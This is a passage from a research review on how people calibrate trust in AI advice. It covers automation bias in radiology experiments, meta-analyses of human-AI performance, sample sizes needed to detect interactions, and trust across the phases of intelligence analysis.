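Experience partly protects people from an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

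| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three points. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. They scored 4.0 on a measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

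*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI. The figures also compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not work with and without the system, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have misjudged alone.

Kim and colleagues compared radiologists' work with and without commercial AI software. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, assessed the same 20 brain scans once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each group gave 30 ratings of places that the software had wrongly marked as aneurysms. Without the software, the inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of the 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm, but with it they were certain in only 7. The count for moderately experienced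 radiologists fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19. The inexperienced group also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the 30 ratings with the software, compared with 9 without it.

But the inexperienced group, whom the false marks misled most, also gained the most from the correct marks. With the software, the share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69 per cent to 100, while the other two groups had found at least 94 per cent without help. An organisation that took the tool away from its juniors to prevent false alarms would therefore miss more aneurysms. All three groups also worked faster with the software.

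### Who gains overall

If inexperienced people gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, their experience may be a poor predictor of whether AI helps them on balance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this with 140 radiologists, who each estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the correct probability on a scale of 0 to 100, and defined the AI's effect as the reduction in this error.

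The AI's effect varied considerably among radiologists. Without help, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI increased one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4. After the researchers corrected for measurement noise, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain more, either separately or together. The radiologists whom the combined model predicted would gain more improved by 0.070 points, and those it predicted would gain less improved by 0.091. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the groups, but a large one is unlikely.

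Skill did not predict the gain either. A simple analysis of these data would have seemed to show that AI helps the weakest most, but that pattern can arise by chance. Suppose 100 equally good analysts, who each get 75 per cent right in the long run, judge 20 reports alone and then 20 with an AI that has no effect. Some will score 60 per cent alone through bad luck. With the AI, they will average about 75 and seem to have gained 15 points, while those who scored 90 alone through good luck will seem to have lost 15.

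Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using one set of X-rays to measure each radiologist's unaided skill and a different set to measure the AI's effect. They found no reliable link between unaided error and benefit from the AI, although each extra point of unaided error had seemed to bring 0.36 points of additional benefit when the X-rays were not separated this way. Radiologists who did better alone generally still did better with the AI.

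The AI's own errors mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size. The researchers infer that radiologists struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But the pattern was unclear when the researchers measured how well the radiologists distinguished patients with a condition from those without it.

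These results are compatible with the two experiments on wrong advice because an inexperienced radiologist's large gains and losses can average out to the same overall effect as an expert's small ones. The experience groups also differed. The least experienced radiologists in the aneurysm experiment had at most a year of training, while Yu and colleagues divided their participants at six years.

Other radiology experiments had mixed results on whether AI helps less experienced doctors more. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists assessed 50 X-rays alone and then 50 with AI. Average scores rose from 593 to 613 for junior doctors, from 597 to 622 for intermediate ones and from 599 to 616 for seniors. The gains were similar, though practice could explain some of them, because the radiologists always used the AI second. *The virtual reference radiologist* reports the largest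 gains among the least experienced, but the AI raised the total number of correct diagnoses only from 181 to 188 out of 240. Dividing those seven extra diagnoses by experience and type of scan left very few in each group.

In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, AI raised agreement among junior radiologists from 0.506 to 0.611 and among seniors from 0.538 to the same level, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement could also rise because everyone followed the same wrong advice, but average accuracy improved too. The size of the improvement varied between radiologists, and one may have become less accurate.

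These experiments concern images, so the results may not hold for text. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a generative model's errors, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' third experiment do suggest this effect.

### Confidence and personality

Confidence in their own answers may partly explain why experienced users are less swayed by wrong AI advice. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less confident in their ratings than the other groups, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who were surer of their own answers resisted wrong arguments better.

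The aneurysm experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In most cases where the AI made radiologists more suspicious, they had confidently ruled out an aneurysm when working alone. This is partly because they had done so in 56 of the 90 ratings, so most changes were bound to start from that judgment. The order of work probably mattered too, because the researchers told participants to look at the AI's marks first, before they had formed an opinion to defend. Confidence may protect an analyst who judges a report before seeing the AI's verdict, but do little for one who sees the verdict first.

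Personality also seems to affect reliance. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites evidence that reliance on AI varies with general trust in automation, need for cognition, neuroticism and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them). The paper also suggests that people who dislike risk may underuse an accurate system, while people who tolerate risk may trust a faulty one too much. This is reasonable, but the paper presents it as a possibility, not a finding.

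Marusich and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept an AI's answer. A system can do this by asking for the person's decision first, delaying its recommendation, or showing it only on request. These measures improved decisions and helped people with a high need for cognition more than others, though this difference alone would not be a crossover interaction.

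A person's past behaviour may predict their reliance on an AI better than a personality test does. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Swaroop and colleagues in which people who relied too much on an AI in one block of questions tended to do so in the next. This suggests that overreliance is partly a stable habit, but it doesn't show that the habit carries over to other tasks. For example, an analyst who accepts every machine translation may still question machine forecasts.

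### When task and user change the AI's effect

An interaction is a difference between differences. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were 59.9 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, and very experienced radiologists were 36.8 points less accurate. The interaction between suggestion quality and experience is the gap between these figures, 23.1 points. Every group did better with right suggestions, so this isn't a crossover interaction.

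An algorithm's effect can also depend on the task. Yu and colleagues found that more accurate predictions led to better results for eight of the 15 chest conditions, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. For bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), more accurate predictions tended to lead to worse results. This may be due to how probable these conditions were and how radiologists used the predictions, but Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a mental process from it. A developer who knew only the average result would have expected greater accuracy to help with every condition.

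In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for such differences across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each of 370 comparisons, they calculated how people with AI performed relative to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. They reported the result as Hedges' *g*, the difference measured in standard deviations. A positive *g* means the combination beat both.

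| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination showed a gain on creative tasks, though this could be due to chance because it came from only 34 comparisons. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was reliable. Creative work often includes routine parts that an AI does well, which leaves people free to supply the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

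Relative skill made the largest difference, and it reversed the effect of combining people with AI. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. To gain from a weaker AI, people have to follow it in the right cases, because simply blending the two sets of answers should lower their score. Someone who scores 80 per cent and moves halfway towards an AI that scores 60 should end up near 70. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. They did not test this explanation, though the experiment with birds and hotel reviews would lead us to expect it.

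They did not find that explanations, confidence scores or the type of participant made a reliable difference. They suspected that these factors interacted, so that an explanation might help with one kind of AI and not another, but 106 experiments were too few to test this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and analyse experiments on generative AI, which the earlier meta-analysis had hardly covered. Their synthesis was larger, with 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, and found the same overall pattern. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

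Other results differed from the 2024 analysis. People improved more when the AI gave an explanation, and crowdworkers improved less than other participants. Dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI separate subtasks, was associated with better results on both measures. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance.

The result for explanations is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks, because it concerns only improvement over people working alone. When an AI is better than its users, they improve simply by following it more often.

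Crowdworkers gain less, and they and other laypeople took part in most experiments on reliance, so those experiments may understate how much professionals gain. But crowdworkers often do short tasks with fixed options and little at stake, so their lower gains may be due to the tasks rather than the type of participant.

The effects of task type and relative skill are also hard to separate. In the 2026 data, AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decisions, while the two were closer on creative tasks, so an apparent effect of task type could be an effect of relative skill. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat the results as ideas for experiments. Their automated method adds some uncertainty. A second AI agent agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83 per cent of those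 made from full papers, and the researchers' own checks were small.

### Why firm findings on interactions are scarce

Detecting an interaction usually takes many more people than detecting an average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) calculated the figure in the title under simple assumptions. He explained the reasoning again in a 2023 post with the same title.

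Imagine an experiment with *N* analysts, half of them experts and half novices. Half of each group see explanations with the AI's answers and the other half don't. Within each of the four resulting groups, scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of explanations, or main effect, is the difference between two averages that each come from *N*/2 people. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is

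√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect of explanations on experts minus their effect on novices. It combines four averages, each from *N*/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *N*, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

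For example, if explanations raise accuracy by 12.5 points for experts and 7.5 for novices, the main effect is the average, 10 points, and the interaction is the difference, 5 points. An effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 per cent chance of being statistically significant. With σ at 15 points, the experiment therefore needs about 71 analysts to detect the main effect and about 1,130 to detect the interaction.

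The smaller experiment would have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction. If it did detect it, it would overestimate its size more than threefold on average, because only an unusually large estimate can be significant in so small a sample. A manager who read about the result might build separate tools for experts and novices because of a reported difference of 17 points, when the true difference is 5.

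The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which Gelman calls a reasonable baseline. If explanations raised accuracy by 15 points for experts and 5 for novices, the interaction would be as large as the main effect and the factor would be 4. If they raised it by 20 points for experts and not at all for novices, the factor would be 1. *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a factor of 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 for one a quarter of the size. The two calculations use different scales but agree, because with standardised variables Gelman's half-size interaction has a coefficient a quarter as large as the main effect's.

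In a crossover interaction, an explanation helps one group and harms another. If it raised experts' accuracy by 12 points and lowered novices' by 3, the interaction would be 15 points, and about 125 analysts would be enough to detect it. But this would show only that the effects differ. Withholding explanations from novices would be justified only if a study showed that explanations harm them. That means distinguishing a 3-point loss from zero using only the novices, who are half of the sample, and it would take almost 1,600 analysts in total.

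Interactions with traits such as need for cognition may be even harder to detect. A reader of Gelman's 2023 post objected that the factor of 16 is too optimistic, because imperfect measurement weakens interactions more than main effects. If a questionnaire puts some people in the wrong group, the groups will seem more alike than they are. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned to recruit about 100 Americans for a sorting game with a robot that could handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. They chose that sample size to detect small-to-medium effects of personality and culture. By Gelman's reasoning, they might need about 1,600 people to learn whether those effects change with the robot's ability.

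Published small studies nevertheless often report interactions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, offers two main explanations. Researchers may try several ways of dividing participants until one gives a significant result. Or they may find a significant effect in one group but not another and conclude that the groups differ, without testing the difference.

In the chest X-ray experiment with 111 radiologists, junior doctors gained 20 points with AI and senior doctors gained 17, but only the seniors' gain was statistically significant. This difference in significance does not show that AI helped seniors and not juniors, since the juniors' gain was larger.

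Kim and colleagues also tested each level of experience separately, and reported that false marks significantly affected the inexperienced radiologists but not the others. They did not test whether the groups differed. Experience probably did matter, because the inexperienced radiologists made 12 fewer confident dismissals out of 30, while the very experienced made no fewer. But with only three radiologists in each group, one unusually suggestible trainee could explain much of the difference.

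Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each person work both with and without the AI, as Yu and colleagues did for most of their comparisons. This removes the noise that differences between people add to the scores. It reduces the number of people needed for main effects and interactions alike, so detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect still takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

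Testing whether the effects of algorithm, task and user all depend on one another requires even more analysts. The experiment compares the interaction between explanations and expertise in one task with the same interaction in another, which divides the analysts into eight groups and doubles the standard error again. If the three-way interaction is half the size of the two-way one, or 2.5 points in the earlier example, detecting it would take about 18,000 analysts.

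## Trust at each phase of an analysis: experiments and analysts at work

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to make separate decisions, such as how to read a mammogram or answer a medical question. In an analysis, each decision builds on the one before, and what the analyst can check changes along the way. She may therefore have good reason to trust an AI system in one phase and almost none in another.

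The National Academies compared how intelligence analysts do each activity now with how they might do it alongside AI. The second column below is based on that comparison, and the other two are inferred from what the analyst has in front of her in each phase.

| Phase | What the AI supplies | What the person can check | Error she is likeliest to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Questions that other analysts have entered and rated | Whether a question makes sense and matters to her readers | A clear question that isn't quite the right one |
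| Gathering and filtering | A selection of reports | The reports in the selection | A relevant report that never reaches her |
| Analysing | Hypotheses, with evidence for and against them | The steps, the data and the sources, if she has time | A plausible step that answers a slightly different question |
| Reporting | A draft | Each sentence against its source | An omission, or a claim that is too certain |

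In the survey's account, one phase also limits the next, because the system looks for evidence only on the hypotheses that analysts rate highest. If the analyst watching for a coup gives a low rating to the idea of a mutiny over pay, the system won't look for the evidence that might have changed her mind. Her role in reporting changes too, because she reviews a draft based on sources the machine chose instead of assembling the sources herself.

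Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, divide the work of answering a question with data into four steps. An analyst turns a real-world goal into a question about particular data, expresses that question as a mathematical problem, chooses an algorithm to solve it, and runs the algorithm as code. Trust can fail at each step, because the data may not represent the cases that matter, the model may not capture the question, the algorithm may give a poor approximation, or the code may contain a bug. The first step covers framing and gathering, and the other three belong to the analysis.

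### Framing the question

Broderick and colleagues use a study of microcredit, or small loans in developing countries, to show how much depends on the first two steps. It combined seven trials from seven countries to find out whether such loans do good. All seven measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption, and fewer measured outcomes such as community health. Someone also had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counts as consumption or investment. The study estimated the average effect, which can be positive even if a few borrowers gain a lot and others lose. A policymaker may instead want to know whether most borrowers benefit. Software could calculate the average correctly and still mislead her, and checking the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem.

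An AI can also misread a question that the person thought was clear. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, imagine an analyst who asks how many items bought in November were returned. He wants the number of different products, which is two, but the assistant counts units and answers five. Gu and colleagues expect such errors to persist however good the models become, because ordinary language can be ambiguous.

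There is little evidence on how people judge AI help with framing. *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the AI, that gave 13 analysts suggestions for planning an analysis. Whether a suggestion helped depended on subtle features of the context. This design can show how analysts react to suggestions, but not whether they would trust a real system's suggestions to the right degree. Measuring that would require a standard for a good question, which is much harder to set than an answer key for X-rays.

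### Gathering and filtering

An analyst can judge the reports that a filter passes to her, and after a few weeks she may know roughly what share are worth reading. But she learns almost nothing from them about the reports it rejects, so she has to read some of those too. Suppose 40 of a night's 4,000 reports are relevant and the filter rejects 3,940. It misses 2 relevant reports if it catches 95 per cent of them, and 12 if it catches 70 per cent. If she reads 200 randomly chosen rejected reports a night for five nights, she should find about three relevant ones at the 70 per cent rate, and usually none or one at 95 per cent. Reading those 1,000 reports at half a minute each takes more than eight hours. This is feasible, but she is unlikely to do it unless her organisation sets aside the time.

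In security operations centres, analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They depend on filters because automated tools produce more alerts than people can investigate. Malamas and Koutras (2026) simulated such a centre in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*. Participants, not all of whom were professional analysts, worked through a series of alerts while an AI tool recommended how seriously to take each one. Some recommendations were deliberately misleading.

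Some participants accepted more and more recommendations, spent less time on each and called their decisions "obvious". Others lost trust after an early error and kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right. Assertive wording made people more likely to accept a recommendation, including some who had been sceptical. Participants who already resisted the tool took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts.

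The persistent distrust is hard to explain with Lee and See's feedback loop, in which distrust lasts because people stop using a machine and so learn nothing more about it. The resistant participants kept seeing and checking the tool's recommendations, so they had evidence that could have restored their trust, but one session may have been too short to restore it.

It is also unclear whether early errors caused the resistance. Malamas and Koutras compare participants who received misleading recommendations early with those who received correct ones, but they write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the system behaved the same way for everyone. If so, the participants differed in how they reacted to the sequence, perhaps because of temperament or previous experience. The study would then show that people settle into habits of reliance or resistance, but not that an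 early error determines which habit they form.

Because analysts can't see what a filter rejects, they may judge it by the people behind it. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) studied 30 incidents that he and a colleague, Harper, had collected from US intelligence professionals. In each incident, the person had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. He found 27 instances in which other people's dealings with the system had affected that trust, 17 of them involving events before the person used it.

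In ten of the 17, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in the other seven on how people had labelled or entered the data. One participant complained that the analysts who labelled the training data "were not allowed to rate their confidence" and could not answer "I don't know". That is a good reason to doubt the filter, because one trained on forced guesses will probably repeat some of them. But this evidence is indirect, and a filter that experienced analysts helped to build may still miss reports.

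These 17 influences date from before first use, but trust may have changed later. For example, an analyst might learn who labelled the data only after the tool had failed, and then blame the labels. Dorton also acknowledges that bad input data may affect trust only because it is a sign of poor performance, and that some of the incidents may be more about how well the system suited the work than about trust.

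### Answering before or after the AI

When the analyst turns from gathering reports to weighing them, she can form her own view before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of the three forms of cognitive forcing mentioned earlier. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the photographs.

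In two of the designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required them to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
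| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had worked without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people accepted its right suggestions about 72 per cent of the time when the suggestions appeared immediately and 67 per cent with forcing. Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell by 16 points and acceptance of right ones by only about 5, so people got better at telling them apart. But wrong suggestions were too rare for this to make much difference to overall accuracy, which did not reliably improve.

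Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. These figures suggest that it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, though this threshold is rough because the 5-point loss could be due to chance. The analyst therefore has reason to think first about the system's verdicts on hypotheses, which are wrong four times in ten, but not about every date it extracts, since 98 per cent of those are correct.

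The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses the design its staff prefer might therefore let more errors through.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied only when participants saw the AI's predictions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the predictions together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the predictions and could revise.

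Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgements, and switched in only about 5 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with it. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65 per cent of the time, while those who saw the predictions from the start did so 71 per cent of the time.

The AI marked a finding with a red triangle whenever its confidence reached 60 per cent, which allows a further estimate of its influence. Radiologists who saw the predictions from the start identified 20 per cent of findings just below this threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who answered before seeing the predictions, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent, a jump of 15 points. The triangle can't have caused most of that smaller jump, because these radiologists rarely revised their answers after seeing it. The findings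 on either side of the threshold must therefore have differed in other ways. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is the estimated effect of seeing the triangle early.

Seeing the AI's output first did not make the radiologists reliably more accurate. They were right on 91 per cent of findings, compared with 90 per cent for those who answered first and 94 per cent for the AI alone. On findings that experts usually agree about, seeing the output first was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (96 per cent, against 94 for those who answered first) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62 against 66). Answering first therefore protected the radiologists from some errors but also meant they got less help from the AI. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

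The order mattered less for urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, radiologists marked it as present 67 per cent of the time if they saw the AI first and 65 per cent if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical diagnoses. The result needs repeating, because they chose this comparison after seeing the main results and the study had 19 participants.

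The two experiments point to different risks. The lay participants still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions under cognitive forcing, whereas the professionals who gave their own answer first almost never changed it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. An analyst who records her own view before seeing the AI's may therefore need a second rule, such as writing down why she rejects the AI's answer.

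Trust depends on what people can do with an answer as well as when they see it. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (2023) reports two controlled studies of optimisation, in which a program searches for the best solution to a problem such as planning delivery routes. Showing people intermediate solutions could lead them to trust the program too much. Letting them modify the final solution and explore alternatives led to better-calibrated trust.

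A likely reason is that a series of improving solutions looks impressive whether the program finishes close to the best one or far from it. Someone who swaps two stops on a route and sees it get longer has tested the solution. The analyst could test a verdict the same way, by removing one report and seeing whether the system changes its conclusion. This could show her that the verdict depends entirely on a single doubtful source, which a display of the system's progress would not.

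### Checking an analysis the AI has done

AI increasingly does the calculation while the analyst checks it. Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses that an AI assistant had supposedly carried out for an intern. The professionals had to decide whether each analysis was right. They could read the assistant's explanation and code, and look at the data before, during and after each step. In 39 of their 52 checks, the analysis contained an error.

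In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They tended to turn to the data, asking whether the numbers made sense, only after something looked wrong. This order is risky because a person who starts with the AI's account may come to judge the result by it. One participant looked through the original data, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The participant accepted a wrong answer because it matched this expectation, which had come from the same source as the error.

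Other participants found errors by looking at the data themselves. One noticed that the table contained a brand called Nivea Men, which the AI had left out when it selected Nivea products. Another compared the number of rows in a merged table with a quick mental estimate and saw that they didn't match. Both checked the AI's work against something other than its own explanation. An analyst can do the same by estimating the answer from the data before she reads how the AI reached it, much as she might record her own verdict on a hypothesis first.

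Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks. Since 39 involved an error, they noticed nothing wrong in at least five flawed analyses. They had been warned that the AI might misread the request, had practised on an example with an error, and could take their time, so people would probably miss more in ordinary work. But Gu and colleagues wanted to observe how people check, and their sample is too small to estimate how often errors get through.

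They also limited each task to one request and one response. Language-model agents can now carry out a whole analysis, as they did for Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis of experiments on generative AI. Agreement between two agents, which Vaccaro and colleagues used as one check, is weaker evidence than a comparison with the right answer, because both agents can make the same mistake. A person who receives only the finished result has even less evidence for judging it, since she hasn't seen which papers the agents rejected or why.

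One response is to have people examine an agent's plan before the agent starts work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to the plans an AI proposes for a writing task, and warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A plan is short enough to read closely, and a mistake in the question is easiest to correct at this point, but the plan can't show which reports a search will miss.

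Experts who build models also struggle to know when to trust them. For *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon interviewed data scientists at a national laboratory, and they describe gaining confidence in the accuracy of results as a challenge of working with deep learning.

Broderick and colleagues give an example from their own work on *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 US presidential election. The team checked the data, the model and the calculations before publication, but noticed only after the forecast went live that some of its ranges were implausible. The model's assumptions about how opinion in different states moves together were flawed. The team had to rebuild the model and explain the changes publicly.

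These forecasters understood their subject well enough to recognise an implausible result, but an analyst using an agent in an unfamiliar field might miss one. They relied on Stan, a widely tested statistics program, and worried more about the scripts they had written themselves to prepare the data. The same distinction may apply to an agent's analysis, because a well-tested program can give a wrong answer if the agent has just written faulty code to prepare its data.

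### Drafting and reading the report

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for designing AI tools that intelligence analysts can trust. The method uses a scorecard with nine criteria, including sourcing, uncertainty and logical argument, taken from the US intelligence community's standards for its own analysts. Cohen and colleagues applied the method to READIT, a research tool that summarises text for people writing intelligence reports.

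The researchers built two versions of the tool. Both used the same type of language model to summarise news reports, but the fuller version also let people read the original documents, explore how topics were related, and open a page describing the tool. Twenty-three analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one version to search thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot.

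Analysts with the fuller version gave it higher average ratings on eight of the nine criteria. They also reported more trust based on the tool's purpose, one of the three bases of trust in Lee and See's theory. This makes sense if the summaries were equally good, because the extra information should help people understand what a tool is for without convincing them that it is more accurate. These analysts took about ten minutes longer, perhaps because they checked more sources, or only because they had more features to explore.

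The evaluation does not show that the fuller version improved calibration. Cohen and colleagues note that designs based on the scorecard can make people see a system as more trustworthy without guaranteeing better results. To test calibration, researchers could put known errors into some summaries and see whether analysts with the fuller version rejected more of the errors while still accepting the sound summaries.

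A draft can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In *Beyond Trust Building*, a position paper on tools that combine data analysis with interactive charts, Han and Schulz describe a system that averages five rough estimates and reports the result to ten decimal places. The arithmetic is right, but the precision suggests more certainty than the estimates support. An AI draft might similarly turn three uncertain sightings of trucks into "the garrison has moved". The analyst can catch this if she checks both the facts and the strength of each claim against its source.

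The report's readers also have to decide how far to trust it, and they may have already seen the AI's answer. In one of Dorton's incidents, analysts took a month or more to establish a figure that an AI system had estimated much sooner. They gave a range, which was less satisfying to people who had already "latched on to the AI output" and now had to tell their superiors that the output was wrong. The analysts had not relied on the AI's number, but their caution did not stop people who received it directly from doing so.

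### Where the laboratory and the workplace differ

Randomly assigning people to designs can show that a design changed their decisions, but usually only over a short period; Buçinca and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes. Watching people check analyses shows how they miss errors, but 22 volunteers who know they are being watched may be unusually careful. Interviews cover whole careers, but people describe the incidents they remember, and a dramatic failure is easier to remember than months of ordinary use. Dorton's incidents therefore show what can affect trust, but not how often it does or whether the resulting trust was justified.

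In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people either saw the correct answer after every question or never saw it, whereas analysts at work sometimes get partial feedback from one another. In one of Dorton's incidents, a separate intelligence team confirmed that a threat identified by the AI was in the area. In another, analysts elsewhere reported that the AI must have been wrong, but it was right. Such feedback makes calibration more achievable than an experiment without feedback suggests, but some of it is wrong, and an analyst who believes the wrong feedback could lose trust in a good system.

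In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, and they had probably gained most of that experience without AI. Two of Dorton's participants said that colleagues who depended on AI no longer learned or kept up the knowledge they needed to notice its errors. If this is common, an analyst who has worked with a system for ten years might be worse at noticing its errors than one who has worked for ten years without AI.

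Usage records could help to settle this by showing how often an analyst opens the cited reports, how long she spends on each draft and what she changes, from her first week to her second year. None of these studies has such records. The closest evidence is that some participants in the simulated security centre spent less time on each decision as the session went on. Even a long record of declining checks would be ambiguous, because an analyst may check less out of complacency or because she has learned which outputs need checking. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how many errors were in the outputs she left unchecked.

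### How a filtering error reaches the report

None of these studies follows the same people through all four phases, so they can't show how often an error in one phase survives to the end. Han and Schulz argue that when a system's input data are untrustworthy, the problem carries through to the conclusions people draw. The garrison case shows how this could happen even if the analyst makes no mistake after the filtering.

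Suppose she at first considers two explanations for the garrison's movements equally likely: the officers are acting without orders, or they are on a planned exercise. She asks the system for reports of troop movements. It passes her three relevant reports, each twice as likely to appear if the officers are acting without orders as if they are on an exercise. It rejects a local newspaper notice about road closures for an exercise, because the notice doesn't mention troops. That notice would be 16 times as likely to appear if the exercise were real.

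If the reports are independent of one another, she can multiply the odds by the weight of each. With the three reports she has, the odds that the officers are acting without orders are

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

With the newspaper notice, they would be

8 ÷ 16 = 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

She reports 89 per cent. She has weighed her evidence correctly, and a colleague who checks all three citations will find that every sentence in the draft matches its source. These checks may make her more confident, but they could not have revealed the missing notice. The error began with the wording of her request, which led the system to treat the notice as irrelevant.

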